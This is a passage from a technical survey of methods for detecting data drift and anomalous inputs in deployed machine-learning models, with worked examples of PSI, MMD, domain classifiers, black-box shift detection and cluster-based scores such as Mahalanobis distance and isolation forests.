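- *Harbormaster* (2026), which describes a system for spotting unusual ship movements, replaces any share below one in a million with one in a million. The empty bin then adds 1.15 to PSI.
- The unstable population indicator spreads one extra input evenly over all the bins. This reduces the bin's contribution to about 0.70.
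- Adding half an input to every live bin reduces it to about 0.22.
- Potgieter and colleagues define PSI so that it skips empty live bins, and the bin adds nothing.

The choice of fix can therefore determine whether there is an alert. With ten equal bins and a window of 50 live inputs, at least one bin will be empty about 5% of the time even without drift. Under the one-in-a-million rule, each of those windows will have a PSI above 1, several times the customary limit.

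It is safer to merge sparse bins before looking at the live data, so that each bin is expected to receive at least five live inputs. The chi-squared statistic is another option, since it stays finite unless a bin is empty in the reference sample. A category that appears for the first time in live data should trigger its own alert, because it may be a new product or a misspelled code, and merging would hide it.

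### Statistical significance and effect size

Calibrated cut-offs reduce false alarms in small samples, but in large samples they flag changes that are too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, the share of men among a lender's 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so the change is almost certainly real, but few lenders would care. Calibrated PSI has the same problem. Du Pisanie and Visagie tested a change in which one of ten equal bins fell from 10% to 9.5% and another rose to 10.5%. With 100,000 borrowers, PSI detected it more than 99.9% of the time.

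An effect size, unlike a p-value, measures how large the difference is, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to act. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues propose two effect sizes for drift. One divides the change in each bin by the standard deviation of belonging to that bin, then averages the results using the reference shares as weights:

$$\Gamma = \sum_i q_i \frac{|p_i - q_i|}{\sqrt{q_i(1-q_i)}}$$

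The lender's $\Gamma$ is 0.01 and the delivery company's is 0.23. Their other proposal is the overlap, $\sum_i \min(p_i, q_i)$, the share of the two distributions that coincides. The overlap is 99.5% for the lender and 80% for the delivery company, so 20% of the delivery company's trips would have to change bins to restore the old distribution. Neither formula includes the sample size, but chance still affects both measures in small samples.

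The overlap is easier to interpret, and it also did better in their tests. They simulated 10,000 customers and moved about 5% of them between groups in each of six features. The overlap was between 93% and 96%, close to the true change, while PSI stayed below 0.025 for every feature. They had recommended treating a $\Gamma$ above 0.1 as important, but that limit would have missed four of the six changes, so they used 0.05 for this example. Because they chose the lower limit after seeing the results, the example provides little evidence of how well it would work on new data.

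Du Pisanie and Visagie had earlier proposed using the largest relative change in any bin, $\max_i |p_i - q_i|/q_i$, and letting the business decide how much change to tolerate. This measure is simple, but small bins can distort it. In the later review, an income group with about 3% of customers grew by 0.7 percentage points by chance, a relative change of 24%, which exceeds a tolerance of 20%.

Potgieter and colleagues build the tolerance into the test itself. Their population resemblance statistic is the chi-squared statistic divided by the number of live inputs:

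$$\text{PRS} = \sum_i \frac{(p_i - q_i)^2}{q_i}$$

An ordinary chi-squared test checks for any change at all, while their test checks whether any bin has changed by more than a tolerance $\delta$. They recommend rebuilding the model only when PRS exceeds the largest value that chance is likely to produce when every bin is within the tolerance.

$\delta$ is hard to choose. Potgieter and colleagues recommend tying it to the random error in each bin's share, which shrinks as the sample grows. For 10,000 borrowers in 20 equal categories, their setting allows each 5% category to move by only 0.15 percentage points. The limit for rebuilding is then a PRS of 0.0044, not far above the 0.0030 of an ordinary 5% test, so small changes still trigger a rebuild. A fixed tolerance of one percentage point would raise the limit to about 0.05. For large samples, it therefore makes more sense to base the tolerance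 on how much change the business can accept.

A simpler approach is to require both a significant p-value and a large enough effect. *Harbormaster* partly does this. It reports drift when PSI is at least 0.1 and the KS test's p-value is below 0.05, but also whenever PSI reaches 0.25, whatever the p-value. The second condition brings back the false alarms in small windows, so it would be better to always require both. The required effect size will differ between features, because a model may rely heavily on one and hardly use another. Becker and colleagues likewise doubt that any fixed threshold for data quality could suit every use.

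### Changes that separate tests miss

All five measures can be exactly zero for every feature when only the relation between features changes, as with the hospital's swapped drug doses. Suppose a lender records each applicant's income as low or high and the loan they want as small or large.

| Applicants | Reference | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, small loan | 40% | 10% |
| Low income, large loan | 10% | 40% |
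| High income, small loan | 10% | 40% |
| High income, large loan | 40% | 10% |

Half of the applicants still have a low income and half still want a small loan, but the correlation between income and loan size has changed from +0.6 to −0.6. Most applications for large loans used to come from people with high incomes and now come from people with low incomes, which could greatly affect a model that predicts defaults.

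Combining the separate scores does not help. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* suggests summing the squares of the features' scores, but here every score is zero, so the sum is zero too. Testing more features separately only adds false alarms, so *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* also evaluates detectors with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests.

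Treating each combination of income and loan size as a bin does reveal the change, with a PSI of 1.66. This works for two features with two values each, but ten features with ten bins each have ten billion combinations, and nearly all of them would be empty in any realistic sample.

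## Measuring change across many features at once

Joint tests compare whole inputs, so they can detect a change in how features relate without counting every combination of values. The three main families all use a sample of old inputs and a sample of new ones. Maximum mean discrepancy measures how similar inputs are within each sample and between the two. A domain classifier is a model trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones. Black-box shift detection compares the deployed model's outputs on the two samples.

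### Maximum mean discrepancy

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) builds several statistical tests on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If nothing has changed, a live input should, on average, be as similar to the reference inputs as to other live inputs. MMD measures how far the data depart from this pattern.

A function called a kernel supplies the similarity of two inputs. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

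$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\lVert x - x' \rVert$ is the distance between the inputs and $\sigma$ is the kernel's width. Identical inputs have a similarity of 1, and inputs many widths apart have a similarity close to 0. With $m$ reference inputs $x_i$ and $n$ live inputs $x'_j$, the unbiased estimator of the squared MMD is

$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(x_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(x'_i, x'_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x'_j)$$

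The first two terms are the average similarities within each sample, and the third is twice the average similarity between the samples. The first two terms leave out each input's similarity to itself, which is always 1 and would push the result above zero even without drift. The estimator therefore averages zero when nothing has changed, and individual results can be negative.

Suppose the reference sample is {0, 1}, the live window is {2, 3} and the kernel is $\exp(-d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between two values. The two values within each sample are 1 apart, so their similarity is $e^{-1}$, or 0.368. The four pairs with one value from each sample are 2, 3, 1 and 2 apart, and their similarities average 0.101. The squared MMD is 0.368 + 0.368 − 2 × 0.101, or about 0.53.

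A permutation test shows whether 0.53 is more than chance would produce. It pools the inputs, divides them at random into two new samples of the original sizes, and recomputes the squared MMD. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a value at least as high as the real one. Four values split into two pairs in only three ways:

| Split | Squared MMD |
|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} | 0.53 |
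| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | −0.02 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | −0.52 |

The real split has the highest value, so the p-value is one in three. Two samples of two can never give a lower p-value, however far apart they are, and equal-sized samples need at least four points each to get below 0.05. Realistic samples have too many splits to try them all, so software draws a few hundred or a thousand at random.

The permutation test assumes that the inputs are independent. A thousand consecutive frames from one camera are nearly identical, and they will almost always differ in some way from last month's frames. Sampling frames further apart reduces this problem.

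### Kernel width and computing cost

MMD misses a change when the width $\sigma$ is far too small or far too large. In the example, a width of 0.1 makes every pair of values look completely different, and a width of 100 makes every pair look almost identical, so the squared MMD is practically zero in both cases. The usual choice is the median distance between all pairs of pooled inputs, which is 1.5 here and gives a squared MMD of 0.78. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) treats this as a reasonable default for data with many features. But it can be a poor choice for inputs in well-separated clusters, because the median may reflect the gap between clusters and be too large to reveal a change inside one of them.

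As with Wasserstein distance, engineers usually divide each feature by its standard deviation first, so that income in euros does not outweigh age in years.

With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, as *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) notes. MMD can therefore detect the lender's drift from the previous section, where only the relation between income and loan size changed. If we code low income and small loans as 0, code high income and large loans as 1, and use a kernel width of 1, the squared MMD is 0.14.

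The main drawback is the amount of computation, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size. Two samples of 1,000 contain about two million pairs, and two samples of 100,000 contain 20 billion. A faster approximation, random Fourier features, converts each input into the values of a few hundred random wave-like functions of its features, then compares the average values between the two samples. Its computation grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

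### Least-squares density difference

Least-squares density difference (LSDD) is a related measure that some drift-detection libraries offer alongside MMD. If $p$ is the density of live inputs and $q$ the density of reference inputs, it estimates

$$\int \left(p(x) - q(x)\right)^2 dx$$

For the lender's four combinations of income and loan size, the equivalent sum of squared differences is 4 × 0.3², or 0.36.

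*Density-Difference Estimation* (Sugiyama, Kanamori and colleagues, 2012) models the difference between the two densities directly, as a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps centred on the inputs. Solving a set of linear equations gives the best weights. Estimating each density separately and then subtracting can smooth away the difference, because good density estimates tend to be smooth. The method picks the bumps' width by cross-validation, rather than by the median rule used for MMD. It tries several widths and keeps the one that does best on held-out inputs.

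The difference becomes much harder to estimate as features are added. In LSDD's error bound, the leading term for the squared error shrinks roughly as $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of samples, $d$ is the number of features and $\alpha$ describes how smooth the difference is. With $\alpha = 2$, halving that term takes about 2.4 times as much data for one feature and 64 times as much for 20. Detecting a difference may take less data than estimating it, but the bound is still a good reason to use LSDD on a short embedding instead of raw pixels.

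### Domain classifiers

A domain classifier turns drift detection into an ordinary prediction problem. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe five steps:

1. Label every reference input 0 and every live input 1, using equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the inputs set aside.
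5. Calculate how likely that accuracy would be by chance.

If nothing has changed, the labels are unpredictable and the accuracy should be close to 50%. With $n$ test inputs, it varies by chance with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/(4n)}$, which is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 inputs and 5 points for 100. An accuracy of 54% is therefore 2.5 standard deviations above 50% with 1,000 inputs, for a two-sided p-value of about 0.01, but only 0.8 above with 100 inputs, for a p-value of about 0.42. Counting only results above 50% halves these p-values.

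The same accuracy also gives an effect size. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) uses the fact that the total variation distance is at least twice a classifier's advantage over chance. This distance is one minus the overlap from the previous section. If the classifier's true accuracy is 54%, at least 8% of the distribution has moved and the overlap is at most 92%. The real change may be larger, because a better classifier might find more of it.

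The lender's data show how much the type of classifier matters. A logistic regression that gives income and loan size separate weights has nothing to learn, because neither feature has changed on its own. A decision tree that uses both together can reach 80% accuracy, the highest possible here.

Flexible classifiers can detect more kinds of change, but they need more training inputs, which leaves fewer for the test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula for the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real change. If the classifier's true accuracy is 54% and the significance level is 0.05, the power is about 81% with 1,000 test inputs and about 20% with 100.

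In their own experiments, a small network with 20 hidden neurons, given 138 to 394 test examples, distinguished papers from different subject areas of a machine-learning conference in every trial. Full MMD did so in 88% to 100% of trials, depending on the subjects, and a linear-time version of MMD did so in as few as 24%.

A domain classifier also helps explain an alert. Engineers can look at the live inputs it most confidently classifies as new, or check which features it relies on. They need to remove timestamps and sequential order numbers before training it, since these would let it separate old from new perfectly even when there is no drift that matters.

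### Black-box shift detection

Black-box shift detection runs the deployed model on both samples and compares its outputs. The name reflects that the method needs only the outputs and no access to the model's inner workings. Lipton and colleagues developed it for label shift, where it has a firm justification. If pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as before, the model will treat each kind of patient as before, so its predictions can change only because the mix of patients has changed:

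$$P_{\text{live}}(\hat{Y}) = \sum_y P(\hat{Y} \mid y)\, P_{\text{live}}(y)$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the model's prediction and $y$ runs over the possible correct answers. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of patients with pneumonia and 5% of everyone else. It flags 6.7% of all patients when 2% have pneumonia, and 10.1% when 6% have it. An engineer can also work backwards from the 10.1% and recover the 6% without new labels, by calculating (10.1 − 5) / (90 − 5).

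This works only if the training data include every class that appears in live use, and if the model responds differently to each class. A classifier that flags half of all patients whether or not they are ill will still flag half when the number of ill patients changes. With more than two classes, the second requirement is that the confusion matrix, the table of predictions against correct answers, is invertible.

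Outside label shift, a change in the outputs still means that the inputs have changed, but the reverse does not hold.

One common version counts the predicted classes and applies a chi-squared test. The other runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test on the model's probabilities for each class and applies a Bonferroni correction. With ten classes, it flags drift if at least one p-value is below 0.005. The second version keeps more information, since a model's confidence can drop from 99% to 60% without changing the predicted class.

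### The comparison in *Failing Loudly*

Rabanser and colleagues compared all three families on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They simulated ten kinds of shift, including added noise, rotated and enlarged images, missing examples of one class, and adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations designed to fool a classifier. Most shifts affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. They took between 10 and 10,000 images from the shifted set, repeated each test on five random splits, and used a significance level of 0.05.

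| Method | 50 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's class probabilities, KS tests | 47% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Model's predicted classes, chi-squared test | 12% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier | 11% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Raw pixels, KS tests | 26% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 22% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Compressed images, MMD | 40% | 43% | 61% | not run |

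The percentages are the share of shifts detected, averaged over every type and strength. Testing the model's class probabilities worked best at every sample size, even though most of the shifts were not label shifts. The domain classifier did badly with 100 images or fewer, partly because it used half of them for training. MMD was tested on at most 1,000 images because of the computation it requires. MMD did best on images that an untrained neural network had compressed to 32 numbers.

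Average detection rates hide large differences between shifts. Using class probabilities from 50 images, the test detected 61% of shifts that affected every image but only 24% of those that affected 10% of images. Even with 10,000 images, it detected only 66% of the shifts that affected 10% of images. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection, which scores inputs one at a time, may suit such cases better. The faintest noise was detected only 10% of the time with 10,000 images, while a window containing only images of the digit zero, some of them distorted, triggered an alert every time with 20 images.

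They were surprised that separate tests with a Bonferroni correction did about as well as MMD. This is probably partly because the shifts they chose, such as noise and rotation, change individual pixels and outputs as well as the relations between them. Pullu and colleagues used artificial data streams in which only the rule linking inputs to labels changed, with the label included as an extra column. MMD detected the change in all five families of streams, while column-by-column KS tests missed it in two.

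Rabanser and colleagues also found a shift that nobody had introduced, between the training and test images of MNIST, which were supposedly split at random. The images that the domain classifier ranked as most unusual included many sixes. On average, the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$, far below the corrected limit of $6.3 \times 10^{-5}$. Their check for harm gave no cause for concern.

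The results have held up reasonably well. When Pullu and colleagues repeated three of the methods in 2026, their detection rates differed from the original rates by three to five percentage points on average. But the images are tiny by current standards, and neither dataset resembles a hospital's patient data or a retailer's order data.

### Subgroup shifts in retinal images

A subgroup shift makes some kinds of input more common without introducing any new ones. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) simulated such shifts in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, using 130,486 retinal images from 31,805 patients in California. They had trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy, which is eye damage caused by diabetes. The model caught between 50% and 79% of the cases needing referral, depending on the patient's ethnicity, so a change in the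 mix of patients could seriously affect its results.

Their simulated live data contained only one subgroup at a time, such as images of merely adequate quality or patients with other eye diseases. They compared a domain classifier with a version of MMD in which a neural network learns the kernel, training both on 1,000 images from each distribution before the test. The table shows the share of shifts detected for different numbers of test images from each distribution.

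| Live images | Method | 50 test images | 100 test images | 500 test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other eye diseases only | Domain classifier | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| | MMD, learned kernel | 26% | 40% | 100% |
| Adequate quality only | Domain classifier | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| | MMD, learned kernel | 12% | 15% | 42% |
| Female patients only | Domain classifier | 4% | 8% | 4% |
| | MMD, learned kernel | 9% | 12% | 18% |

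The domain classifier's detection rates for female patients are close to its 5% false-alarm rate, so it had learned nothing useful. Human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal image either. But with 30,000 training images from each distribution, the classifier detected this shift 79% of the time.

Koch and colleagues ran MMD on images 96 pixels across instead of 512 because of its memory use. The lower resolution was not the main reason for its poor results, since a domain classifier limited to 96 pixels still detected 98% of the quality shifts with 500 test images. Network size mattered far more. A shallow classifier detected only 18% of these shifts, while the 50-layer network they normally used detected 100%. Lopez-Paz and Oquab had seen no significant gain from more flexible classifiers, but their data were much simpler.

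With 100 test images, KS tests on the grading model's outputs and the domain classifier both detected every shift to patients with other eye diseases. The KS tests failed to detect a shift to Latin American patients, who already made up about 69% of the images, or to female patients. Such shifts may barely change the overall distribution of grades.

The domain classifier ranked first in Koch and colleagues' comparison and near the bottom in *Failing Loudly*, but the sample sizes in the two studies are not comparable. *Failing Loudly* counted every live image, including those used to train the classifier. Koch and colleagues counted only the test images, so their result for 100 images required 1,100 live images. A clinic that takes one image from each of 50 patients a day would need about three weeks to collect them.

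All three methods easily detected a shift to images too poor for a doctor to read, which were absent from the historical data. The domain classifier needed only about 100 training and 50 test images from each distribution.

### Small windows of aerial images

A drone on a rescue mission needs to detect drift quickly, so Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested detection on windows of 16, 32 and 64 aerial photographs. They trained classifiers on one collection of photographs and then ran them on two others gathered independently. The accuracy of ResNet-18, a fairly small image model, fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on one collection and from 97.5% to 88.2% on the other. The accuracy of ViT-B/16, a larger model, fell less, from 98.8% to 91.5% and from 97.9% to 93.3%.

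The detectors compared embeddings taken from just before each classifier's final layer. Detection generally improved with window size, but the differences between methods were large. The Cramér–von Mises test had a consistently high detection rate, even with 16 images. It is related to the KS test but adds up the gaps between two cumulative curves instead of taking the largest. A detector based on Hellinger distance, which compares histograms, rarely raised an alert in small windows. Almansour and Tonguz reported detection rates only for shifted windows, so a test that raises too many false alarms would also look good.

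Speed depended on the software as well as the statistical test. The KS test ran faster in Alibi Detect than in NannyML, another monitoring library. Alibi Detect can run MMD and LSDD on a graphics processor, so they took less time than the tests that ran on an ordinary processor, even though they involve more arithmetic. These timings exclude the wait for the window to fill, which is often much longer. At one photograph every two seconds, a window of 64 takes over two minutes to fill.

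Scoring each photograph separately avoids that wait. Six such methods took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per photograph with ResNet-18, but they separated the two collections only moderately. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar photograph, they ranked the unfamiliar one as more unusual 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### MMD on millions of rows

Pullu and colleagues tested MMD on the 137.5-million-row table from the retailer Trendyol. They added an artificial yes-or-no label to each row and changed the rule for assigning it partway through the table. They then used MMD with random Fourier features to compare each of 50 successive blocks of about 2.75 million rows with 100,000 reference rows.

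MMD flagged 80.4% of the changed blocks and 3.2% of the others when the new rule altered between 5% and 10% of all labels. It flagged none of the changed blocks when the rule altered fewer than 0.6% of labels, despite the millions of rows. The new rule also changed how common each label was, so the experiment does not show how well MMD detects changes in the relations between columns alone.

The 3.2% comes from a single block that stood out in every run. This block did not contain the artificial change, but its product collections were 19% larger on average than those in the reference data, so the alert was correct even though the experiment counted it as false. The team also set the cut-off using some of the same unchanged blocks, which makes the false-alarm rate somewhat lower than it would be on new data.

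The approximation took 2.7 seconds per block. Exact MMD took 36 seconds on samples of only 3,000 rows, partly because it also ran 200 permutations. It also flagged 98.4% of the unchanged blocks. The researchers suspect this happened because the kernel width varied between blocks, but they did not confirm this. The same code had reproduced the published results on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so a detector that works on a benchmark still needs to be tested on unchanged production data.

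### Choosing a method

For a deployed classifier with fewer than about 100 live inputs, the best starting point is to run KS tests on its class probabilities, which need no training on live data. Adding a test on embeddings helps catch changes that don't show up in the outputs, but each test then needs a stricter significance level. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor that runs a KS test on a classifier's scores and MMD on its embeddings.

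MMD suits a few hundred to a few thousand inputs with numerical features or short embeddings, especially when the relations between features may change. LSDD is an alternative when the median distance is a poor way to set the kernel's width. Neither works as well on tables that mix numbers with categories, because someone has to choose a distance between categories, such as branch and phone applications. A domain classifier based on decision trees doesn't require that choice.

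For images, a domain classifier is the better choice once there are about a thousand live examples to train on, or far more if the change is subtle. Domain classifiers and MMD with random Fourier features also suit very large tables.

These sizes are rough because detection depends heavily on the kind of change. Koch and colleagues recommend testing the methods on past shifts from the deployed system before relying on them. A team without such records can alter some of its historical inputs, for example by blurring a tenth of the images, and count how often each method detects the change at the planned window size.

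## Scoring a single input against historical clusters

Cluster-based scoring finds the groups in the historical data, then measures how far a new input is from the nearest one. Measuring its distance from the average historical input is simpler, but this rarely works because most historical data contain several groups. If a hospital's archive holds X-rays of chests, hands and knees, their average resembles none of them.

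Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), in *SSD*, set out a version for images without labels:

1. Compute an embedding of every historical input and divide it by its length, so that only its direction matters.
2. Sort the embeddings into clusters.
3. For each cluster, calculate the centre, which is the average embedding, and the spread around it.
4. Embed the new input in the same way and measure its distance from each centre, allowing for the cluster's spread.
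5. Use the smallest of these distances as the score.

Engineers set the cut-off for anomalous inputs using historical inputs held out from steps 2 and 3. If the historical inputs have labels, each class can serve as a cluster and step 2 is unnecessary.

### Mahalanobis distance

Ordinary distance treats every direction alike, but most clusters are wider in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. For a cluster with centre $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the distance of an input $x$ is

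$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}$$

The covariance matrix records how much each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together. If the dimensions vary independently, the formula divides the distance along each one by its standard deviation before combining the results.

Suppose a cluster is centred at the origin, with a variance of 4 along the first dimension and 1 along the second. The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both 4 units from the centre, but the first scores √(16/4) = 2 and the second √(16/1) = 4. If the cluster is bell-shaped, about 14% of its members score above 2 and about one in 3,000 scores above 4.

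Sehwag and colleagues leave out the square root, as do Müller and Hein (2025) in *Mahalanobis++*. Without it, these scores would be 4 and 16. The ranking stays the same, but each version needs its own cut-off. Scores also grow with the number of dimensions. With the square root, a typical member of a bell-shaped cluster scores about 1.4 in two dimensions and about 28 in the 768 dimensions of a BERT embedding.

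The correction matters a lot for embeddings. Sehwag and colleagues checked which directions helped distinguish CIFAR-10 images from those in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The directions in which the CIFAR-10 embeddings varied most were the least useful, yet they dominate ordinary distance.

Estimating the spread takes a lot of data. The covariance matrix for an embedding of 1,024 numbers has 524,800 distinct entries, and the formula fails for a cluster with 1,024 members or fewer because the matrix has no inverse. Müller and Hein use a single matrix for all classes, which averages their spreads and so fits badly if some clusters are much wider than others. *Local Diagnostics of Learned Event Representations for Anomaly Detection at the HL-LHC* (2026), a paper on particle collisions, uses principal component analysis to shorten embeddings from 256 numbers to 64 before clustering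 them. This may remove the direction in which an anomaly stands out.

### k-means, Gaussian mixtures and DBSCAN

In k-means, the engineer chooses the number of clusters, $k$. The algorithm starts with $k$ centres, assigns each historical input to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its inputs, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. This keeps the total squared distance between inputs and their centres low, but rare groups add little to that total, so they may not get centres of their own.

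Suppose 9,950 chest X-rays form one bell-shaped cluster and 50 foot X-rays form another. If the clusters are less than about 12 standard deviations apart and there are two centres, splitting the chest X-rays in half gives a lower total squared distance than giving the foot X-rays their own centre. The foot X-rays then share a centre with half of the chest X-rays, so a new foot X-ray can get a high score even though the hospital has 50 like it.

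A Gaussian mixture describes the history as a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, called components:

$$p(x) = \sum_{k} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of inputs in component $k$. Components can be stretched, tilted or overlapping, and the fit estimates each one's spread separately. The usual score is $-\ln p(x)$, which is high in the gaps between components because few historical inputs lie there.

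This score also penalises rare groups because it includes the weights. Suppose one component holds 50% of the inputs and another of the same width holds 1%. An input at the centre of the rare component scores the same as one 2.8 standard deviations from the centre of the common component. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Modeling Normal Is All You Need*, want to avoid this in industrial plants, where start-up and shutdown are normal but take up little of the record, so part of their detector scores each input against the nearest component and ignores the weights.

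In DBSCAN, the best-known density-based method, the engineer chooses a radius and a minimum number of neighbours instead of a number of clusters. An input with at least that many neighbours within the radius is a core point. Core points within that radius of each other join the same cluster, and inputs farther than that from every core point belong to no cluster.

DBSCAN clusters can have any shape, and the gaps between them belong to no cluster. A rare group gets its own cluster if it is compact enough, however large the other groups are. But if the minimum is 20 neighbours and the group has 15 members, all 15 will usually count as noise. It is also hard to find one radius that suits both dense and sparse groups.

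DBSCAN has no built-in score for new inputs, but a simple choice is the distance to the nearest core point. If this distance exceeds DBSCAN's neighbourhood radius, the input would fall outside every cluster. The distance to a cluster's centre can be misleading, because the centre of a ring-shaped cluster lies in its empty middle.

The inputs that DBSCAN leaves out of its clusters also need careful handling. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) tested six clustering methods in a detector that divides CIFAR-10 images into regions for a neural network to process. Five of them, including k-means, performed about equally well, while DBSCAN did about 4% worse. The researchers had put all of DBSCAN's leftover images into one extra cluster, although those images had little in common.

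### When the number of clusters is wrong

With too few clusters, an input that falls between two groups can look normal. Suppose the embedding has one dimension and the history consists of two equally large groups, centred at 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. An input at 5 resembles nothing in the history. With two clusters, it scores 5. With one cluster, the centre is 5 and the standard deviation is 5.1, so the same input scores 0, the lowest possible score, while typical inputs at 0 and 10 score about 1.

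*Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) measured how using too few groups affects anomaly detection in product photographs. It reports AUROC, the chance that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 50%. Treating all normal photographs as one group reduced AUROC from 97.0% to 92.2% for juice bottles and from 90.3% to 84.9% for splicing connectors.

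Too many clusters can make ordinary inputs look unusual. Splitting a group with a standard deviation of 1 down the middle gives two clusters centred at −0.8 and 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.6. An input at the old centre now scores 1.3 instead of 0, and one at 3 scores 3.7 instead of 3. An extra cluster can also form around faulty records. If 30 blank scans in the history get their own cluster, future blank scans will score as normal.

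The evidence that too many clusters make detection worse is weaker. *Mixture Prototype Flow Matching for Open-Set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) found that 32 components worked better than 8, 16 or 64, but the differences were small. On medical images, going from 8 to 16 components raised the detection score from 0.954 ± 0.017 to 0.960 ± 0.010.

The best number of clusters depends on the data and the representation. Apartsin and Aperstein used a criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises extra components. It favoured 22 to 25 components on three industrial datasets. Sehwag and colleagues found that more clusters helped when the embeddings came from the early layers of their network. The last layers gave the best detection overall, and a single cluster worked best there.

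*Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* uses a stricter procedure. It fits mixtures with one to five components and takes the smallest number that fits held-out images almost as well as the best one. It then tries one fewer component if the clusters overlap too much, if they change when the images are resampled, or if any cluster holds less than 10% of the images. The 10% rule prevents accidental clusters, but a legitimate group with 2% of the images can never have its own cluster.

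A Dirichlet process mixture can determine the number of clusters during fitting, because the weights of unneeded components shrink towards zero. *Anomaly Detection by Clustering DINO Embeddings using a Dirichlet Process Mixture* (2025) applies this to small patches of brain images and drops components whose weight is below a threshold. The threshold has to be low, since a rare but legitimate group also has a small weight.

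### Scores that need no clusters

**Nearest-neighbour distance** is the distance from a new input to the $k$-th closest historical input. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) uses it for software code because different kinds of flaw and different projects occupy separate regions of the embedding space. If $k$ is 1, a single faulty record makes similar faults look normal, but if $k$ is 50, an input from a rare, legitimate group of 20 looks anomalous because its 50th neighbour belongs to another group. The method also requires storing the historical embeddings and searching them for every request.

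**Local outlier factor** (LOF) compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours. Suppose members of one cluster are typically 0.1 from their neighbours and members of another are 1 from theirs. A new input 0.5 from the dense cluster is closer to its neighbours than an ordinary member of the sparse cluster is to its own. But the new input is five times as far from its neighbours as they are from each other, so its LOF is about 5, while the ordinary member's is about 1.

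**Isolation forest** measures how easily random splits separate an input from the rest. As Seldon explains, each tree repeatedly picks a random feature and a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum. Suppose all past customers are aged 20 to 60 except one, who is 100. A random split on age falls between 60 and 100 half the time, which separates the oldest customer at once. Separating a 40-year-old takes many more splits. The standard score is

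$$s(x) = 2^{-h(x)/c}$$

where $h(x)$ is the average number of splits over all trees and $c$ is the number expected for a typical input, about 10.2 for trees built from 256 inputs. An input that takes four splits scores 0.76, and a typical one scores 0.5. Because every split lies within the historical range, an age of 101 and a faulty entry of 10,000 get the same score if the other features match. A range check would catch the faulty entry.

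**Reconstruction error** measures how badly a model trained on historical inputs rebuilds a new input after compressing it. The model is often an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input into a short list of numbers and then tries to restore it. Seldon's software calculates the error as the average squared difference between the original and the copy. Principal component analysis can also compress and rebuild the input, using only the components it keeps.

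An abnormal input can still have a low reconstruction error. The two thermometers from earlier normally agree and range from 20 to 80 degrees. If we keep only the component for their average, readings of 50 and 56 are reconstructed as 53 and 53, an error of 9, but readings of 500 and 500 have an error of zero. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that more complex autoencoders can also perfectly reconstruct anomalies far from normal data.

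This failure can be severe. Sehwag and colleagues trained an autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. Its AUROC was 2.5%, meaning it almost always scored the house numbers as more normal than the familiar images. This is probably because the house numbers contain less detail and are easier to rebuild. The team's own cluster-based score reached 99.6%. Apartsin and Aperstein studied industrial faults that range checks on individual sensors could not separate from normal operation. Two reconstruction-based detectors had AUROCs of 30% to 48% on these faults, while Apartsin and Aperstein's detector reached 84.9% on one of the datasets.

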